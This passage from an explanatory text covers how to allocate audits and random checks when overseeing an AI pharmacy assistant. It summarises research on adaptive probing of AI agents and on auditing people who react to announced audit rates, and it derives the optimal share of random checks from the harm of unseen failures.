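A coverage-based rule can ignore earlier results and send the next check to the region that has had the fewest checks. If the pharmacist divides the questions into 500 regions, 10,000 checks allow 20 for each. If the dangerous pairing has its own region and the system gets half of those replies wrong, 20 checks will almost certainly find an error. But if the failures are spread through a larger region and make up 5% of its replies, there is a 36% chance that 20 checks will miss them all. Dividing that region further would help only if the pharmacist knew which questions to group together.

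#### Probing where records are thin

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, study how to evaluate a new AI agent when most of the available records come from an older system or from people. Their method, CAD, spends a small budget of test runs, called *probes*, on situations that the new agent will often meet but that the records rarely contain. It chooses probes to make this sum as small as possible:

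Σ d² / q

Here d is the share of the new agent's activity made up of a particular action in a particular situation, and q is the share of the old records and probes combined made up of that same action in that same situation. If placing orders will be 10% of the new pharmacy system's work but is only 0.1% of the records, it adds 0.1²/0.001, or 10, to the sum. If probes raise its share to 5%, it adds only 0.2. CAD also takes into account that a probe can reach a situation only through a possible sequence of events.

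Li, Bi and Ding compared CAD with two simpler kinds of probe. One took random actions some or all of the time, and the other ran the new agent, which amounts to sampling from its normal use. The table gives the squared error in a small maze with 100 recorded runs, and the typical error in a driving simulator with 1,000 recorded human drives.

| Method | Maze, 5 probes | Driving, 50 probes |
|---|---|---|
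| Records alone | 8.81 | 0.038 |
| Probes with random actions | 8.49 | 0.031 |
| Probes that run the new agent | 0.74 | 0.023 |
| CAD | 0.085 | 0.011 |

CAD's advantage was largest when there were few probes. With 200 probes, running the new agent was nearly as accurate as CAD in both settings. In one driving test, with 500 recorded runs and 100 probes, running the new agent was slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

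This approach fixes gaps in ordinary experience, which is a different problem from finding rare catastrophic failures. The sum is smallest when each situation's share of the data equals its share of the new agent's activity. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 of the agent's activity would then make up one in 10,000 of the data, however much harm a failure there could do. Li, Bi and Ding estimate average performance and leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work.

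#### Reports from outside the loop

Reports from residents weakened the feedback loop in the police model because they didn't depend on where patrols had gone. Comparing independently built systems can provide another outside signal. Chai gives the same input to many software libraries that are meant to follow the same standard, and any disagreement prompts an investigation, so no one has to know the right answer in advance. A pharmacist could similarly ask two separately developed systems each question and check the replies that conflict. This would miss mistakes that both systems make, a real risk if they learned from the same sources.

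### When people respond to the audit rule

So far we have assumed that errors do not depend on the checks. But taxpayers and benefit applicants may change what they report when they know the chance of an audit. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) analyse an overseer who announces audit probabilities in advance and keeps to them.

In one example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and the other half for a payment of 2. Someone who falsely claims the larger payment and is caught loses 4. If the overseer audits such claims with probability p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, while an honest one is worth 1, so lying is more profitable when p is below one quarter. Just above one quarter, everyone tells the truth. At exactly one quarter, lying and telling the truth are worth the same to people who qualify for the smaller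 payment, and Das and colleagues assume that these people then do whatever is worst for the overseer.

In this model, auditing honest people keeps them honest. If the overseer audits 26% of the larger claims, the audits find no false ones. An overseer who decides where to audit based on past errors might then cut the rate to 10%, and people would again gain by lying. A clean record is therefore a reason to keep a minimum audit rate here, because that minimum helped produce the record.

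Das and colleagues also prove that an overseer gains nothing by adjusting the audit probabilities to the mix of claims received. The proof assumes that no single applicant can noticeably change that mix, and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Because the proof is about adjusting to current claims rather than to earlier audit results, it doesn't directly settle whether it is wise to audit more where errors have already appeared.

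The overseer may also need spare audit capacity. In the example, if every applicant claimed honestly, the overseer would audit only about an eighth of them. But the overseer must be able to audit more than a quarter to deter all applicants from claiming the larger payment at once.

### Choosing the share

The prospect of an audit doesn't reduce the pharmacy system's mistakes about medicines, so deterrence can't justify a minimum number of random checks for them. The pharmacist has to weigh the effort of random checks against the errors they might find.

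Suppose a share a of n checks is random and the rest go to known errors. For simplicity, assume the random checks add nothing to the measurement of known errors. The variance of that measurement is then proportional to 1/[(1 − a)n], so its standard error is 1/√(1 − a) times what it would be if no checks were random. The increase is about 5% if 10% of the checks are random and 41% if half are.

Let u be the unseen mass, meaning the total probability of all kinds of failure that no check has yet found. Each random check then has a chance u of finding a new kind. If there is only one unseen kind, the chance that a × n random checks all miss it is about e^(−anu). Write K for the cost of imprecision when every check goes to known errors, and H for the harm that finding the unseen failure would prevent. The expected cost is

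K / (1 − a) + H × e^(−anu)

The first term rises with a and the second falls. Random checks are worthwhile only if H × n × u is greater than K. In that case, the best share satisfies

K / (1 − a)² = H × n × u × e^(−anu)

For the pharmacy, n is 10,000, and u is 0.00005, which means 50 dangerous replies a month. Suppose K is 1,000 units and finding the problem would prevent one month of harm.

| Harm from one dangerous reply | Harm prevented by finding the problem | Best share of random checks |
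|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 92% |

The best share ranges from none of the checking to nearly all of it, even though the record of past errors is the same in every row. A Good–Turing estimate can give the pharmacist a rough value for u, but the errors already found don't show how much harm a different kind of error would do. Two pharmacies could have identical records even if one had an unseen fault about holiday opening hours and the other had an unseen fault that poisons people. The pharmacist therefore has to judge severity from other knowledge, such as what the medicines can do, what has gone wrong at other pharmacies, and whether the system only answers questions or can also dispense.

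Rarity weakens the case for random checks in two ways. If a failure is ten times rarer, each random check is ten times less likely to find it, and finding it prevents a tenth as many failures. Each failure must therefore do about a hundred times as much harm to justify the same share of checking. Finding a fault that would otherwise continue for years prevents more than one month of harm, but this comparison still holds.

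Even when the formula recommends making 76% of the checks random, those random checks have only a 32% chance of finding the dangerous pairing in a month. A better plan is to use 1,500 checks on the reference book's 300 dangerous pairs first. Another 1,000 could be random, which would leave 7,500 for known errors and raise the typical error there by about 15%. This plan has a 97% chance of exposing the dangerous pairing in the first month if the book lists it, and about a 5% chance if it doesn't.
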